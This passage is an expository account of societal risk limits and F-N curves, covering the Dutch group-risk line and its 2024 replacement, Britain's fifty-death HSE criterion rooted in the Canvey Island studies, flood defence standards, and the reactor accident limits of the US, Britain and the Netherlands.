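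A societal limit is harder to enforce than an individual one. A planner can draw an individual risk contour on a map and keep houses out of it, but societal risk has no such contour. Responsibility is also divided, because a municipality can push a plant's F-N curve over the limit by approving a block of flats nearby, even if nothing at the plant has changed. Jongejan adds that companies had little reason to reduce risk below the legal limits. When they did, new building nearby often cancelled out the improvement, and the new neighbours then complained about noise and smoke.

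Interim rules from 1996 set a separate line for transport, at 10⁻²/N² per year for each kilometre of road, railway or waterway. This is ten times the line for plants, but Jongejan calls it only "seemingly" more lenient. A route on the line along its whole length is allowed the same risk per 100 metres as one entire plant.

### Sharing a national limit among a thousand sites

The Dutch line follows from a rule for the whole country, E + kσ ≤ 100β, as the previous section showed. TU Delft attributes the rule to a 1985 report by the government's advisory committee on flood defences and to papers from the 1990s by the Delft engineer Vrijling and colleagues. The rule is based on the idea that accident statistics show which risks society accepts. Its advocates apply it nationally because local decisions that are each reasonable could add up to a national total that nobody would accept.

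The two systems from the first section illustrate the effect of the rule. The first kills one person every 100 years, and the second kills 100 people every 10,000 years. If a failure always kills exactly N people, the standard deviation is σ = N√(p(1−p)).

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure per year (p) | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Deaths per failure (N) | 1 | 100 |
| Expected deaths per year (E) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
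| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.0995 | 1.0 |
| E + 3σ | 0.31 | 3.01 |

The second system scores about ten times higher only because its deaths come all at once. TU Delft mistakenly gives this system's standard deviation as 0.1, using the formula √(Np(1−p)). That formula is correct when 100 people each die or survive independently, but in a group accident they die together. With TU Delft's value, both systems would score 0.31, and the rule would give no extra weight to large accidents.

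For chemical plants the calculation uses β = 0.03, so the national total may not exceed 3. The second system's total of 3.01 is almost exactly at that limit. A country with a single hazardous site could therefore accept a 100-death accident there once in 10,000 years, which is a point on the line 1/N².

With more sites, they have to share the allowance. The formula for the height of the line is

C = (100β / (k√N_A))²

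where N_A is the number of independent sites. With k = 3 and β = 0.03, one site gives C = 1 and a thousand sites give C = 10⁻³. Each site gets a thousandth of the national frequency because the variances of independent sites add up.

If all thousand sites were exactly on the line, the country would on average have an accident with ten or more deaths once a century, one with a hundred or more once in 10,000 years, and one with a thousand or more once in a million years. An accident that killed at least 22 people, as Enschede did, would happen about once in 480 years. One accident is not enough to refute such an estimate, and many Dutch sites were above the line in 2000.

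The derivation has several weaknesses as a justification for the line. The LPG memorandum appeared a year before the committee's report, so the line cannot have come from this calculation. The figure of 1,000 sites also looks too low, since about 800 LPG stations alone failed the 1984 limits, and every additional site lowers C. The rule also fits poorly with the accident statistics it is supposed to rest on. Driving a car has a policy factor of 1, which would limit road traffic to a score of 100, but TU Delft's own figure for Dutch traffic deaths is 650 a year.

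Another problem with equal sharing is that a filling station gets the same allowance as a refinery. Jongejan argues that using a uniform line confuses equity with efficiency. In his view, an individual limit should be the same everywhere because it protects each person from bearing too much of the risk. He sees a societal limit as a way to get the most safety for the money, so it should be strict where reducing risk is cheap and more lenient where it is expensive. He says this follows from a utilitarian standard, in which only outcomes count. One practical objection is that operators would then benefit from exaggerating the cost of safety measures, which a uniform line gives them no reason to do.

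### What the limits changed on the ground

The clearest documented effect of the 1984 limits was on LPG stations, about 800 of which had to be adapted, moved or closed. According to Ale, the government dealt with only 204 before the money ran out. The other 600 or so had to wait until after the Enschede disaster, when the government drew up a national inventory of sites that exceeded the safety standards. The memorandum limited both individual and societal risk, so it is unclear how many stations failed because of the societal line alone.

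The Dutch government tried to extend the societal limit to airports, but it allowed Schiphol, the airport near Amsterdam, to exceed it because compliance would have cost too much.

Trains carry dangerous goods from the port of Rotterdam through Dordrecht, so the municipality could not build freely beside the railway. It wanted the transport companies to invest in safety so that it could build houses there. According to Jongejan, the two sides did not reach a deal, although the city received a 6 million euro subsidy for its emergency services. He uses the case to argue for cost-benefit analysis, which would show whether the land was worth more than the safety measures would cost. Here too, the restrictions came from the transport rules as a whole and not from the societal line alone.

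The government sometimes paid to remove a hazard. Regular chlorine transport by rail ended in 2006, after the government paid the chemical company Akzo Nobel 65 million euros to relocate its chlorine production.

Some safety improvements freed land for building. In 2005 the LPG industry agreed to put a heat-resistant coating on its road tankers, which makes them less likely to explode in a fire. The risk contours around filling stations shrank, so municipalities could build closer to the stations. The coating makes explosions less frequent, but new houses nearby increase the number of people an explosion could kill.

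The exact form of the line may have mattered less than these disputes suggest. Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared Dutch and British regulation and concluded that the same number can mean different things in the two legal systems. Yet he was surprised to find that land use and levels of risk ended up very similar in the two countries.

### Flood defences

The Dutch treated floods differently. After the 1953 flood, which killed 1,835 people, the government set up the Delta Committee. Van Dantzig, a member, chose the level of protection by cost-benefit analysis, minimising the cost of dikes plus the discounted expected losses from future floods. Jongejan points out that these analyses were linear in deaths, so a flood that killed 1,000 people counted ten times as much as one that killed 100. Under such an analysis, the flood probability should be roughly ten times lower when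 potential losses are ten times larger, whereas the line for plants requires a frequency a hundred times lower.

The resulting standards were stated as water levels. The dikes around Central Holland, for example, had to withstand a level that the sea exceeds once in 10,000 years on average. The probability of a flood could be higher, because the standard covered only water flowing over the top, and dikes can also fail in other ways. The standard also applied to each section separately, although one breach is enough to flood the whole area. The probability could also be lower, because engineers usually built dikes higher than required to allow for a rising sea and sinking land.

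The old flood policy had no limit on individual or societal risk. Jongejan estimated the individual risk behind a sound dike at up to about 10⁻⁵ per year, by multiplying a flood probability of around 1 in 1,000 by a 1% chance of dying in a flood. That is ten times the limit for a house near a chemical plant.

He also found a flaw in the linear method, which assumes that people can insure themselves fully against floods at a fair price. In the Netherlands they could not. The risk therefore reduces their welfare by more than the expected loss, and the dikes should be stronger than the method calculates. This supports some aversion to large losses but does not determine the exponent.

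New standards limiting the probability that flood defences fail have applied since 2017. According to TU Delft, they draw on a method with three criteria (individual risk, societal risk and economic cost), of which the strictest decides. The basic individual limit is 10⁻⁵ per year, which allows a flood once in 10,000 years if a flood kills one in ten of the people exposed. For a flood that would kill 1,000 people, the societal line in TU Delft's worked example allows about 10⁻⁷ per year. Dutch flood policy therefore adopted ideas from industrial safety a few years before the Netherlands dropped the societal risk line for industry.

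### Attention areas since 2024

The Environment and Planning Act (*Omgevingswet*) came into force on 1 January 2024. Authorities still test individual risk against a limit, but according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, attention areas for fire, explosion and toxic clouds replace group risk. The idea of attention areas came from the two chambers of the Dutch parliament. A government decision note, *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), describes an attention area as a place where people inside buildings may not be sufficiently protected in an accident without extra measures.

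For most industrial sites, the boundary of an attention area is the distance at which the heat, pressure wave or indoor dose of toxic gas from an accident falls to a value set by decree. For transport routes, the distances are the same everywhere, at 30 metres for fire and 200 metres for explosion.

Anyone who wants to build homes, schools or offices in an attention area needs approval from an authority that must still take group risk into account, but the law no longer sets a line on the F-N graph for judging that risk. Municipalities still use the old definition of group risk. Gemeenteblad (2024), the official municipal gazette, defines it as the yearly probability that at least ten people die.

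The government gives its reasons in the explanatory note to a draft decree, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026). Under the old system, councillors had to judge safety from an abstract F-N curve produced by a complex calculation. They often did so late in the planning process, when some safety measures were no longer possible. The calculation also ignored measures that can save lives, such as turning a building so that its escape routes lead away from the hazard, or giving fire engines better access.

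The new system makes it harder to compare decisions. Two municipalities can reach opposite conclusions about similar plans near similar plants, and both comply with the law. Under the old system, an authority could also approve a plan whose risk exceeded the line, but the public could see by how much.

Much of the draft decree fixes problems that local authorities reported with the new rules. For example, the environmental agencies that handle permits for municipalities and provinces had asked how to assess activities missing from the national list, such as refuelling ships with liquefied natural gas. The draft would add these activities to the list, and the ministry expects a risk calculation for such a site to cost 3,000 to 7,000 euros.

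In areas at risk of fire or explosion, a municipality can require new buildings to meet extra safety standards, and must do so for very vulnerable buildings such as hospitals. The rules were also unclear about whether a municipality that had not yet decided where such a building would go had to impose the standards on the whole area. The draft would let it limit the standards to the very vulnerable buildings. It would also end the automatic fire standards along 271 road sections and 51 stretches of railway, where the municipality would decide whether to apply them unless a very vulnerable building was planned.

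The gap was larger for toxic gas along transport routes. The Act introduced fire and explosion areas for these routes but none for toxic clouds, and the draft would add one of 300 metres. Before 2024, authorities had to weigh group risk within 200 metres of a route. For plans further away, they had to consider how rescue services would respond and whether people could escape on their own, and for toxic gas this wider zone could extend several kilometres. A housing estate one kilometre from the track would be outside the 300-metre area.

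The draft also covers fireworks. Many of the depots that store up to 10,000 kg of them are in residential areas, and 25 years after the Enschede disaster there is still no complete list of their locations. The regional emergency services asked for one, and the draft would put every depot on the national register of hazardous sites, at a cost to municipalities of at most 500 euros each.

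## The British criterion of fifty deaths

Britain's official limit on societal risk is a single point on the F-N graph, whereas the Dutch limit was a line. Since 2001 HSE has proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The 1 in 5,000 figure comes from studies of Canvey Island, an inhabited island in the Thames estuary with oil and gas installations close to homes.

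### The Canvey Island studies

In the 1970s about 33,000 people lived on Canvey Island. Gas, oil and chemical installations stretched for nine miles between the island and Thurrock to the west, and the only two roads off the island met at one roundabout. Two companies had permission to build oil refineries. The local MP, Sir Bernard Braine, opposed them, and in July 1974 he held up the House of Commons overnight with what he called the longest backbench speech in over a century. The government then set up an inquiry, which recommended withdrawing permission for one refinery and having experts investigate all the risks in the area together. Braine gave this account in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1978).

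The Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority did the study for HSE. The employment secretary called it the first such inquiry in Britain and probably in the world (Hansard, 1978). The analysts considered clouds of gas that might drift over houses before igniting, spills of ammonia, releases of toxic hydrogen fluoride, collisions between ships, and explosions that might throw metal from one tank into others. HSE concluded in June 1978 that no existing plant needed to close and that the refineries could go ahead, provided the companies made improvements. According to Braine, these would cut the risks by half and probably by three-quarters.

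Braine was not satisfied. HSE had estimated that people in the area faced three times the risk of people elsewhere in the country, but this was an average over the whole nine miles, and he thought the risk to families next to the gas terminal was probably ten times greater. He also saw no reason why making old plants safer should allow companies to build new ones. A similar problem arose in the Netherlands when safer LPG tankers allowed municipalities to build closer to filling stations.

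The government accepted HSE's assessment. Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock* (1979) reports that by then British Gas was cutting its stock of LPG from over 12,000 tons to about 3,000, and the port authority had told ships to keep below eight knots. HSE advised the council not to allow new housing developments within about a kilometre of each installation. People already lived inside that distance, and the council could still let builders fill gaps between existing houses.

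Critics of the 1978 report questioned its method and the size of its estimates, so HSE commissioned more work. The second report, in 1981, used a revised method and estimated rather lower risks, according to GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*.

In the 1992 revision of its nuclear document, which ONR publishes, HSE wrote that the improvements had reduced the yearly chance of an accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000. It compared this with the Thames Barrier, which protects London from floods and was required to have a yearly chance of overtopping below 1 in 1,000. HSE concluded that where people have little choice but to accept a major risk, its frequency should be below 1 in 1,000 per year and, if possible, below 1 in 5,000. Where they do have a choice, it thought society might reasonably demand less.

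In 2001 HSE wrote that ministers had deemed the improved Canvey risk "just tolerable". But the employment secretary did not mention a frequency or call the risk tolerable in his 1979 statement. The government accepted the risk by letting the plants stay open, but "just" implies that it would have refused a slightly higher one, and the decision does not show that.

### The 1991 transport study

The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances turned the Canvey figure into a limit line. Its study, completed in 1991 for the body that then oversaw HSE, covered the transport of chlorine, ammonia, LPG, petrol and explosives by road and rail, and the handling of dangerous bulk cargoes in ports. Williamson, HSE's chief inspector of explosives, explains in *Risks from the Transport of Explosives* (1992) that the committee preferred societal criteria for goods in transit because a lorry is near any one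 person only briefly, which makes individual risk less relevant.

For explosives, the analysts used 40 years of accident records to estimate how often a load would explode, and filled the gaps with calculations, test data and expert judgement. The only fatal accident in those records killed one firefighter. For road transport, they combined 28 sections of road with 11 sizes of load to get 308 pairs of frequency and deaths, which they added up into an F-N curve. They used twelve V2 rocket attacks in the Second World War to estimate how deadly a blast would be.

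The committee's upper line passes through the "Canvey point", 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year, and has a slope exponent of 1. It is therefore

F = 10⁻¹/N

The committee took the point from the second Canvey report. HSE's figure of 1,500 casualties may include the injured, but HSE did not explain how the two numbers are related. The lower line, 10⁻⁴/N, is a thousand times below the upper one, and risks below it count as negligible. The committee made no adjustment for aversion to large accidents, although some people had raised the question for explosives.

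The upper line protects a single community. If the curve for a route stays below it, no community along that route faces more societal risk than Canvey did. The line is unsuitable for judging national traffic, so the committee added a "national scrutiny level", which is the tolerable risk per tonne of cargo at Canvey multiplied by the tonnage handled nationally.

The same calculation works for a single port. A port that handles a fifth of Canvey's tonnage has a local scrutiny level of 1 in 25,000 per year for 500 deaths. A risk close to that level is about as high per tonne as Canvey's. It may still be tolerable, but the committee wanted a special study of whether the port had taken every reasonably practicable precaution. At a port busier than Canvey, the scrutiny level would be above the upper line, so only the upper line applies. The committee could not decide whether the national scrutiny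 level was also a limit on what the country should tolerate.

None of the risks in the study were intolerable, and few were negligible. The analysts concluded that the national risk from explosives needed to be reduced. They suggested better fire protection on vehicles, since burning tyres were the main source of ignition on the road.

After the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, HSE proposed that a platform's temporary refuge should fail less than once in 1,000 years. HSE also plotted this criterion on the committee's graph, where it would lie exactly on the upper line if a failure killed all 100 people on board. HSE warned against giving this match much weight.

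### From a point to a line

HSE's 2001 criterion uses the same frequency for a much smaller accident. It applies to a "single major industrial activity", which can be everything one company runs on a site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE wrote that the criterion might not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

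The change from 500 deaths to 50 makes the criterion ten times stricter if the exponent is 1. HSE still based the criterion on the risk accepted at Canvey and gave no reason for the reduction. The criterion may be stricter because it is meant particularly for accidents where society has some choice, such as whether a chemical site should continue to operate next to a housing estate. This would fit HSE's 1992 remark that society might demand less risk in such cases, but it does not explain why the reduction was tenfold.

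The criterion is a single point, so it does not set a limit for accidents of other sizes. To extend it, an analyst has to choose a slope. A slope of −1 on logarithmic axes gives the line F = 10⁻²/N, because 50 × 1/5,000 = 10⁻².

In the 2001 document, HSE published only the point and referred readers to another work for ways of extending it. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), HSE assumed a slope of −1 on the logarithmic graph, which is the same as an exponent of 1, and noted that its risk policy unit had confirmed this. It also wrote that Britain had adopted no societal criterion other than the point.

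The line 10⁻²/N was therefore a working assumption inside HSE. Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, report that industry widely uses the 2001 document to set the boundaries between the three bands. A consultant who draws a full upper line on a client's graph adds a slope that the document does not contain.

HSE justified the slope by arguing that it matched past accidents. Past accidents show how often large accidents happen compared with small ones, but not how often people should accept them. The Danish study of 1989 used the same kind of evidence to support an exponent of 2.

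The guidance assumes a lower boundary a hundred times below the upper one, at 10⁻⁴/N. This is also the committee's "negligible" line from 1991, so the move from 500 deaths to 50 lowered only the top of the middle band.

### Planning advice near hazardous sites

HSE does not use the fifty-death point to advise on new buildings near hazardous plants. It reasons that refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with reducing the risk to existing ones. Its advice starts from individual risk, measured as the yearly chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas. Such a dose would cause severe distress to almost everyone and kill highly susceptible people.

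Risk contours at 10, 1 and 0.3 chances in a million per year mark the inner, middle and outer zones around each plant. Councils must consult HSE about building inside the outer contour. HSE generally advises against new housing where the risk is above 10 in a million and does not object where it is below 1 in a million. Between those levels, it considers the size of the development and how vulnerable its residents would be.

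The advice takes account of the people in the new development but not of those already living nearby (O'Donnell, 2009, *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment*, an HSE paper). A series of small housing schemes can therefore each pass while the number of people near a plant keeps growing. HSE recognised in 1992 that each of the 5,000 or more cases it had assessed in 15 years would add very little to the national risk, but that together such developments would add significantly to it if uncontrolled.

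From 1999 the operators of the larger COMAH sites had to report how many people a major accident could affect. HSE used the reports to estimate societal risk around every COMAH site, and found that about 50 of some 1,400 exceeded the fifty-death criterion. The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot added to the pressure to act, and in April 2007 HSE opened a public consultation. Its deputy chief executive said in a press notice on wired-gov that the public had a right to expect regulators to use this information in their decisions.

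HSE then ran trials with three volunteer councils, in areas with seven hazardous sites. It calculated the societal risk for the existing population and for the population each area would have once the council had carried out its development plans. O'Donnell describes two ways of presenting the results. The first compared each site's F-N curve with three parallel lines, which divided the graph into four bands and gave large accidents no extra weight. If a curve was well above the top line, HSE would advise firmly against further building.

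The other was a map of 100-metre squares, each coloured by its expected deaths per year. Further development would be inadvisable in any square with more than 0.01 expected deaths per year. But HSE found it hard to set robust limits for the map, which also could not deal with people along transport routes.

One difficulty was deciding how much dangerous material to assume a site holds. A site's legal consent allows it to hold a stated quantity, and HSE has to assume that the full quantity could be there at any time, even if the company normally holds less. The calculation can therefore prevent building near a half-empty plant. Companies are reluctant to give up a consent that they might need later.

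HSE planned to introduce the new approach in 2010/11, for both planning and accident prevention, if other government departments agreed.

### Screening tools for safety reports

The operators of larger sites must show in a safety report that they have taken all necessary measures against major accidents. Many did not want to pay for a full F-N analysis, which is slow and needs specialists, so HSE developed two quick calculations for its inspectors. ARICOMAH produces a rough score from the frequency and death toll of the worst accident. QuickFN is more accurate and covers common substances such as chlorine. Inspectors used the results to decide how detailed an operator's analysis had to be, and how far the cost of a safety measure could exceed its benefit before the operator could reject it.

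The ARICOMAH score was a weighted risk integral, which gives large accidents more weight than their expected deaths alone would. O'Donnell lists several problems with such scores, which he describes as hard to interpret and not technically robust. The weighting has most effect on the largest accidents, whose estimates are the least certain. A developer could also get a lower total score by splitting a large scheme into several small applications. An inspector who sees only the score cannot tell how much of it comes from expected deaths and how much from aversion to large accidents.

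A 2009 review for HSE found some support for considering aversion in the decision as a whole, but the balance of opinion was against including it in the numerical estimate of risk. HSE told its inspectors to judge by expected deaths per year instead, although both tools still calculated the weighted score.

HSE set the boundaries for expected deaths at 75,000 and 520 but gave no unit. The numbers fit deaths per million years. A curve that follows the line 10⁻²/N up to 1,000 deaths gives 0.075 expected deaths per year, or 75,000 in a million years. A curve that follows 10⁻⁴/N up to 100 deaths gives 0.00052 per year, or 520 in a million years. On this reading, the two values differ by a factor of 144, although the lines are only a factor of 100 apart, because the lower curve stops at 100 deaths rather than 1,000.

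Exceeding the upper boundary had limited consequences. For individual risk, HSE required action in the intolerable band almost regardless of cost. For societal risk, it called the same band "uncomfortably high", and its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Operators were to take cheap measures voluntarily and consider safer technology when a plant reached the end of its life. Societal risk could still affect decisions about precautions, because HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes the principle that judgements of gross disproportion should take account of the possibility of many people being killed at once.

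### The criterion today

The fifty-death criterion remains in force as guidance. HSE still publishes the 2001 document, on a web page updated in July 2024, as the approach its inspectors use to evaluate risks. But HSE has withdrawn the inspectors' guidance that contains the slope, the lower boundary and the enforcement policy, according to a notice on its website in January 2026.

Inspectors still have to consider people off the site. HSE's *Highly flammable liquids*, a guide for assessing safety reports that was on its website in June 2026, tells them to be clear about how ALARP applies to on-site and off-site risks. It also tells them to match the depth of analysis they expect to the site's circumstances.

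### The same numbers in Britain and the Netherlands

The table compares the Dutch line for plants, which the government abolished in 2024, with the two lines from HSE's withdrawn guidance. The figures are frequencies per year.

| Deaths | British upper line, 10⁻²/N | British lower line, 10⁻⁴/N | Dutch line, 10⁻³/N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 50 or more | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
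| 100 or more | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 or more | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |

At 50 deaths, the frequency that Britain calls intolerable is 500 times the Dutch orientation value. The Dutch line starts on the British lower line at ten deaths and falls below it at higher numbers of deaths. A plant could therefore exceed the Dutch line with a risk that HSE would regard as broadly acceptable. For example, the curve for the invented plant in the second section is four times the Dutch line at 200 deaths, but the plant's 344 expected deaths per million years are below HSE's lower boundary of 520. If nobody nearby faced a high individual risk, a British operator of this plant could have relied on established good practice.

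Despite these gaps, Ale found in 2005 that land use and levels of risk were surprisingly similar in the two countries. Part of the explanation is his point that the same number can have a different legal meaning in each country. A yearly risk of one in a million was a binding limit for new homes in the Netherlands. In Britain, HSE does not object to new housing below that level, and a council may allow houses where the risk is higher.

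The two figures also measure different risks, the Dutch one of death and the British one of a dangerous dose. Williamson cites an estimate that a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous dose corresponds to a risk of death of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per year. If the same ratio holds closer to the plant, the risk of death at the British inner contour is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The Dutch limit for homes then falls between the two British contours, in the zone where HSE's advice depends on how many people would live there.

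## Limits on large nuclear accidents

Nuclear engineers were the first to set limits on a graph of accident size against frequency. In 1967 a British engineer drew a limit line for releases of radioactivity, and in 1975 an American study used F-N curves to compare the risks of reactors with those of dams, aircraft and meteorites. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands later set limits on deaths from reactor accidents. Only the Dutch limit becomes steadily stricter as the number of deaths rises. The three countries also differ in which deaths they count.

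### Farmer's curve

In the 1960s regulators judged a reactor by its "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that designers thought could really happen. Designers showed that the plant would withstand this accident and ignored anything worse. F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, rejected this approach in his paper *Siting Criteria* (1967). He saw no logical way to separate credible accidents from incredible ones, because several ordinary failures can combine to cause a disaster. He wanted analysts to consider the whole range of accidents and estimate how often each would happen.

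The horizontal axis of Farmer's graph shows how much iodine-131 escapes from the reactor, and the vertical axis shows the frequency per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Iodine-131 is a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid gland and can cause cancer there. Farmer's line had a slope exponent of 1.5, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer. He chose an exponent above 1 to be stricter with large releases. He also flattened the line for small releases, so that even these had to be infrequent.

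A release is easier to estimate than a death toll because it depends only on the plant. But the same release of iodine does far more harm over a city than over a moor, so Farmer still had to estimate how many people the wind would carry the iodine to when deciding where a reactor could be built.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US government asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. His team published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, in October 1975. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. Analysts doing such an assessment multiply the probabilities along a chain of failures, as in the burst tank example in the second section.

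The team studied two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and used them to represent 100 American reactors. It put the frequency of a melted core at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Most melted cores would kill nobody quickly, because the containment building would hold or the wind would blow away from people. The study's main results for one reactor were:

| Frequency per year | Early deaths | Later cancer deaths per year, for about 30 years |
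|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | fewer than 1 | 170 |
| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 460 |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 860 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 1,500 |

The study's summary plotted 100 reactors on the same F-N graphs as other disasters in the United States. It gave a frequency of once in two years for air crashes with 100 or more deaths, once in 16 years for explosions of that size, and once in 100,000 years for reactor accidents of that size, the same as for meteorite strikes. For 1,000 or more deaths, the frequency was once in a million years for both reactors and meteorites.

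These comparisons left out deaths from later cancers. According to the study's table, an accident that causes about 5,100 cancer deaths (170 a year for 30 years) happens once in a million years at one reactor, so it happens once in 10,000 years among 100 reactors. Counting these deaths therefore makes accidents with 1,000 or more deaths at least a hundred times more frequent than the graph showed.

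Critics also disputed the study's uncertainty estimates, which its summary put at a factor of five in either direction for the frequencies and a factor of four for the consequences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over American reactor regulation in 1975, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis (not the safety consultant cited earlier). The group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the frequencies were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated the error bounds. It blamed a poor database, weak statistics and the difficulty of estimating failures with a common cause.

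Multiplying failure probabilities only works if the failures are independent. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama checked for air leaks with a candle and started a fire that burned more than 1,600 cables. The fire disabled several safety systems at once, including emergency cooling.

The review group still thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a stuck valve let cooling water escape and the operators misread what was happening. Very little radioactivity reached the public. Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on.

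Later experience gives a rough check on the melted-core estimate. By 2020 the world's power reactors had run for about 18,500 reactor-years, with large-scale melting at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 6,200 reactor-years, roughly three times the rate estimated in 1975. Counting Fukushima's three reactors separately gives more than five times the estimated rate. These figures include reactor types that the team never studied. They also provide almost no evidence about the right-hand end of the curve, where the study put accidents with thousands of early deaths at one in a billion years.

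### The American safety goals

After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to work out how safe a reactor should be. An early proposal, *An Approach to Quantitative Safety Goals for Nuclear Power Plants* (NUREG-0739, 1980), included aversion to large accidents. In it, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested counting an accident with N deaths as N^α deaths, with α above 1. If α is 1.2, for example, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 deaths. For a plant with only one possible accident, this has the same effect as a limit line with a slope exponent of 1.2.

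The safety goals that the NRC adopted in 1986 have no such weighting. They say that living near a reactor should add no significant risk, and they define this with two numbers:

- The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person within one mile of the site boundary, should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, so this allows 5 × 10⁻⁷.
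- The risk of death from cancer caused by the plant, for the population within ten miles, should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. That risk was about 2 × 10⁻³ per year, so this allows 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Both numbers limit individual risk, so they don't depend on how many people live near a plant. The first goal allows an accident that kills everyone within a mile to happen once in two million years, whether 100 people live there or 5,000. A limit line with an exponent of 1 would require an accident that kills 5,000 to be 50 times rarer than one that kills 100.

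The goal also adds no penalty for large accidents at a single plant. Where 5,000 people live within a mile, an accident that kills all of them at a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year gives an average individual risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷. An accident that kills 50 of them at 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year gives the same average. The NRC included a goal for society as a whole, which compares the risk of nuclear power with that of other ways to generate electricity, but set no separate number for it. Neither calculation counts cancers more than ten miles away, although a large release can travel hundreds of miles.

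The NRC rarely calculates these risks directly. It uses two surrogates, a core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and a large early release frequency of 10⁻⁵. An early release is one that happens before people nearby can get away. A release frequency of 10⁻⁵ meets the first goal if the release gives the average person within a mile no more than a one-in-20 chance of being killed, because 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷. A core-damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ meets the cancer goal if the resulting chance of a fatal cancer within ten miles is no more than one in 50.

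The 1986 statement also suggested that the frequency of a large release should be below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. This would have been closer to a limit on societal risk, but the NRC staff later gave up trying to define "large".

### Britain's limit for a hundred deaths

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets a limit on the number of deaths. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate first published its safety assessment principles, which guide inspectors, in 1979, and ONR now maintains them. The edition it has been using, *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), contains nine numerical targets, the last of which covers societal risk. According to ONR, the 1988 document on tolerability from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) came out of the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, whose chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, wanted HSE to publish its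 thinking on risk.

Target 9 applies to accidents at a site that cause 100 or more deaths from radiation. The upper limit is 10⁻⁵ per year and the objective is 10⁻⁷ per year. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the next edition, gives the same two frequencies under the name Risk Indicator 9. The indicator counts deaths on and off the site, "either immediate or eventual". The draft also states that the risk framework has no legal status, so an inspector cannot order a change just because a site's risk exceeds either frequency.

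HSE's working line for other industries, 10⁻²/N, allows accidents that kill 100 or more people at a frequency of up to 10⁻⁴ per year. The nuclear limit is ten times stricter and includes cancers that may appear decades later.

Like HSE's fifty-death criterion, Target 9 is a single point. It treats large accidents more strictly than small ones, but an accident with 50,000 deaths faces the same limit of 10⁻⁵ as one with 100. ONR has other controls on the largest accidents. The 2026 draft expects companies to show that they have "practically eliminated" any release that would require protective measures without limit in area or time. They can do this by showing that the release is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely.

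Britain also limits the number of people near a reactor, much as the Dutch interim rule of 1978 limited the number of houses near an LPG station. *Too Close To Home* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes a test in which the planner counts the population in one-kilometre bands out to 30 km and gives more weight to people close to the reactor, based on how radioactive iodine would spread in the air. The weighted total must stay below the equivalent of 1,000 people per square kilometre all round the site, and 5,000 in any 30-degree slice. The test limits the size of an accident regardless of its frequency, so a safer reactor design does not allow more people nearby. The government kept the test in the nuclear planning policy that came into force in December 2025.

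### The Dutch nuclear criterion

The Dutch nuclear criterion uses the same formula as the old line for chemical plants, 10⁻³/N², and starts at ten deaths. A decree under the Nuclear Energy Act sets the criterion, and the authorities must refuse a licence to a reactor that exceeds it. The decree counts only people outside the site who die as a direct result of the accident. It covers later cancers through a separate individual risk limit of one in a million per year.

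The table compares the three countries' rules, in frequencies per year.

| Rule | Deaths counted | 10 or more | 100 or more | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1986 goals | Prompt deaths within 1 mile and cancers within 10 miles, as an average risk per person | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Britain, upper limit | All radiation deaths, immediate or later | no limit | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
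| Britain, objective | All radiation deaths, immediate or later | no limit | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Netherlands | Immediate deaths outside the site | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |

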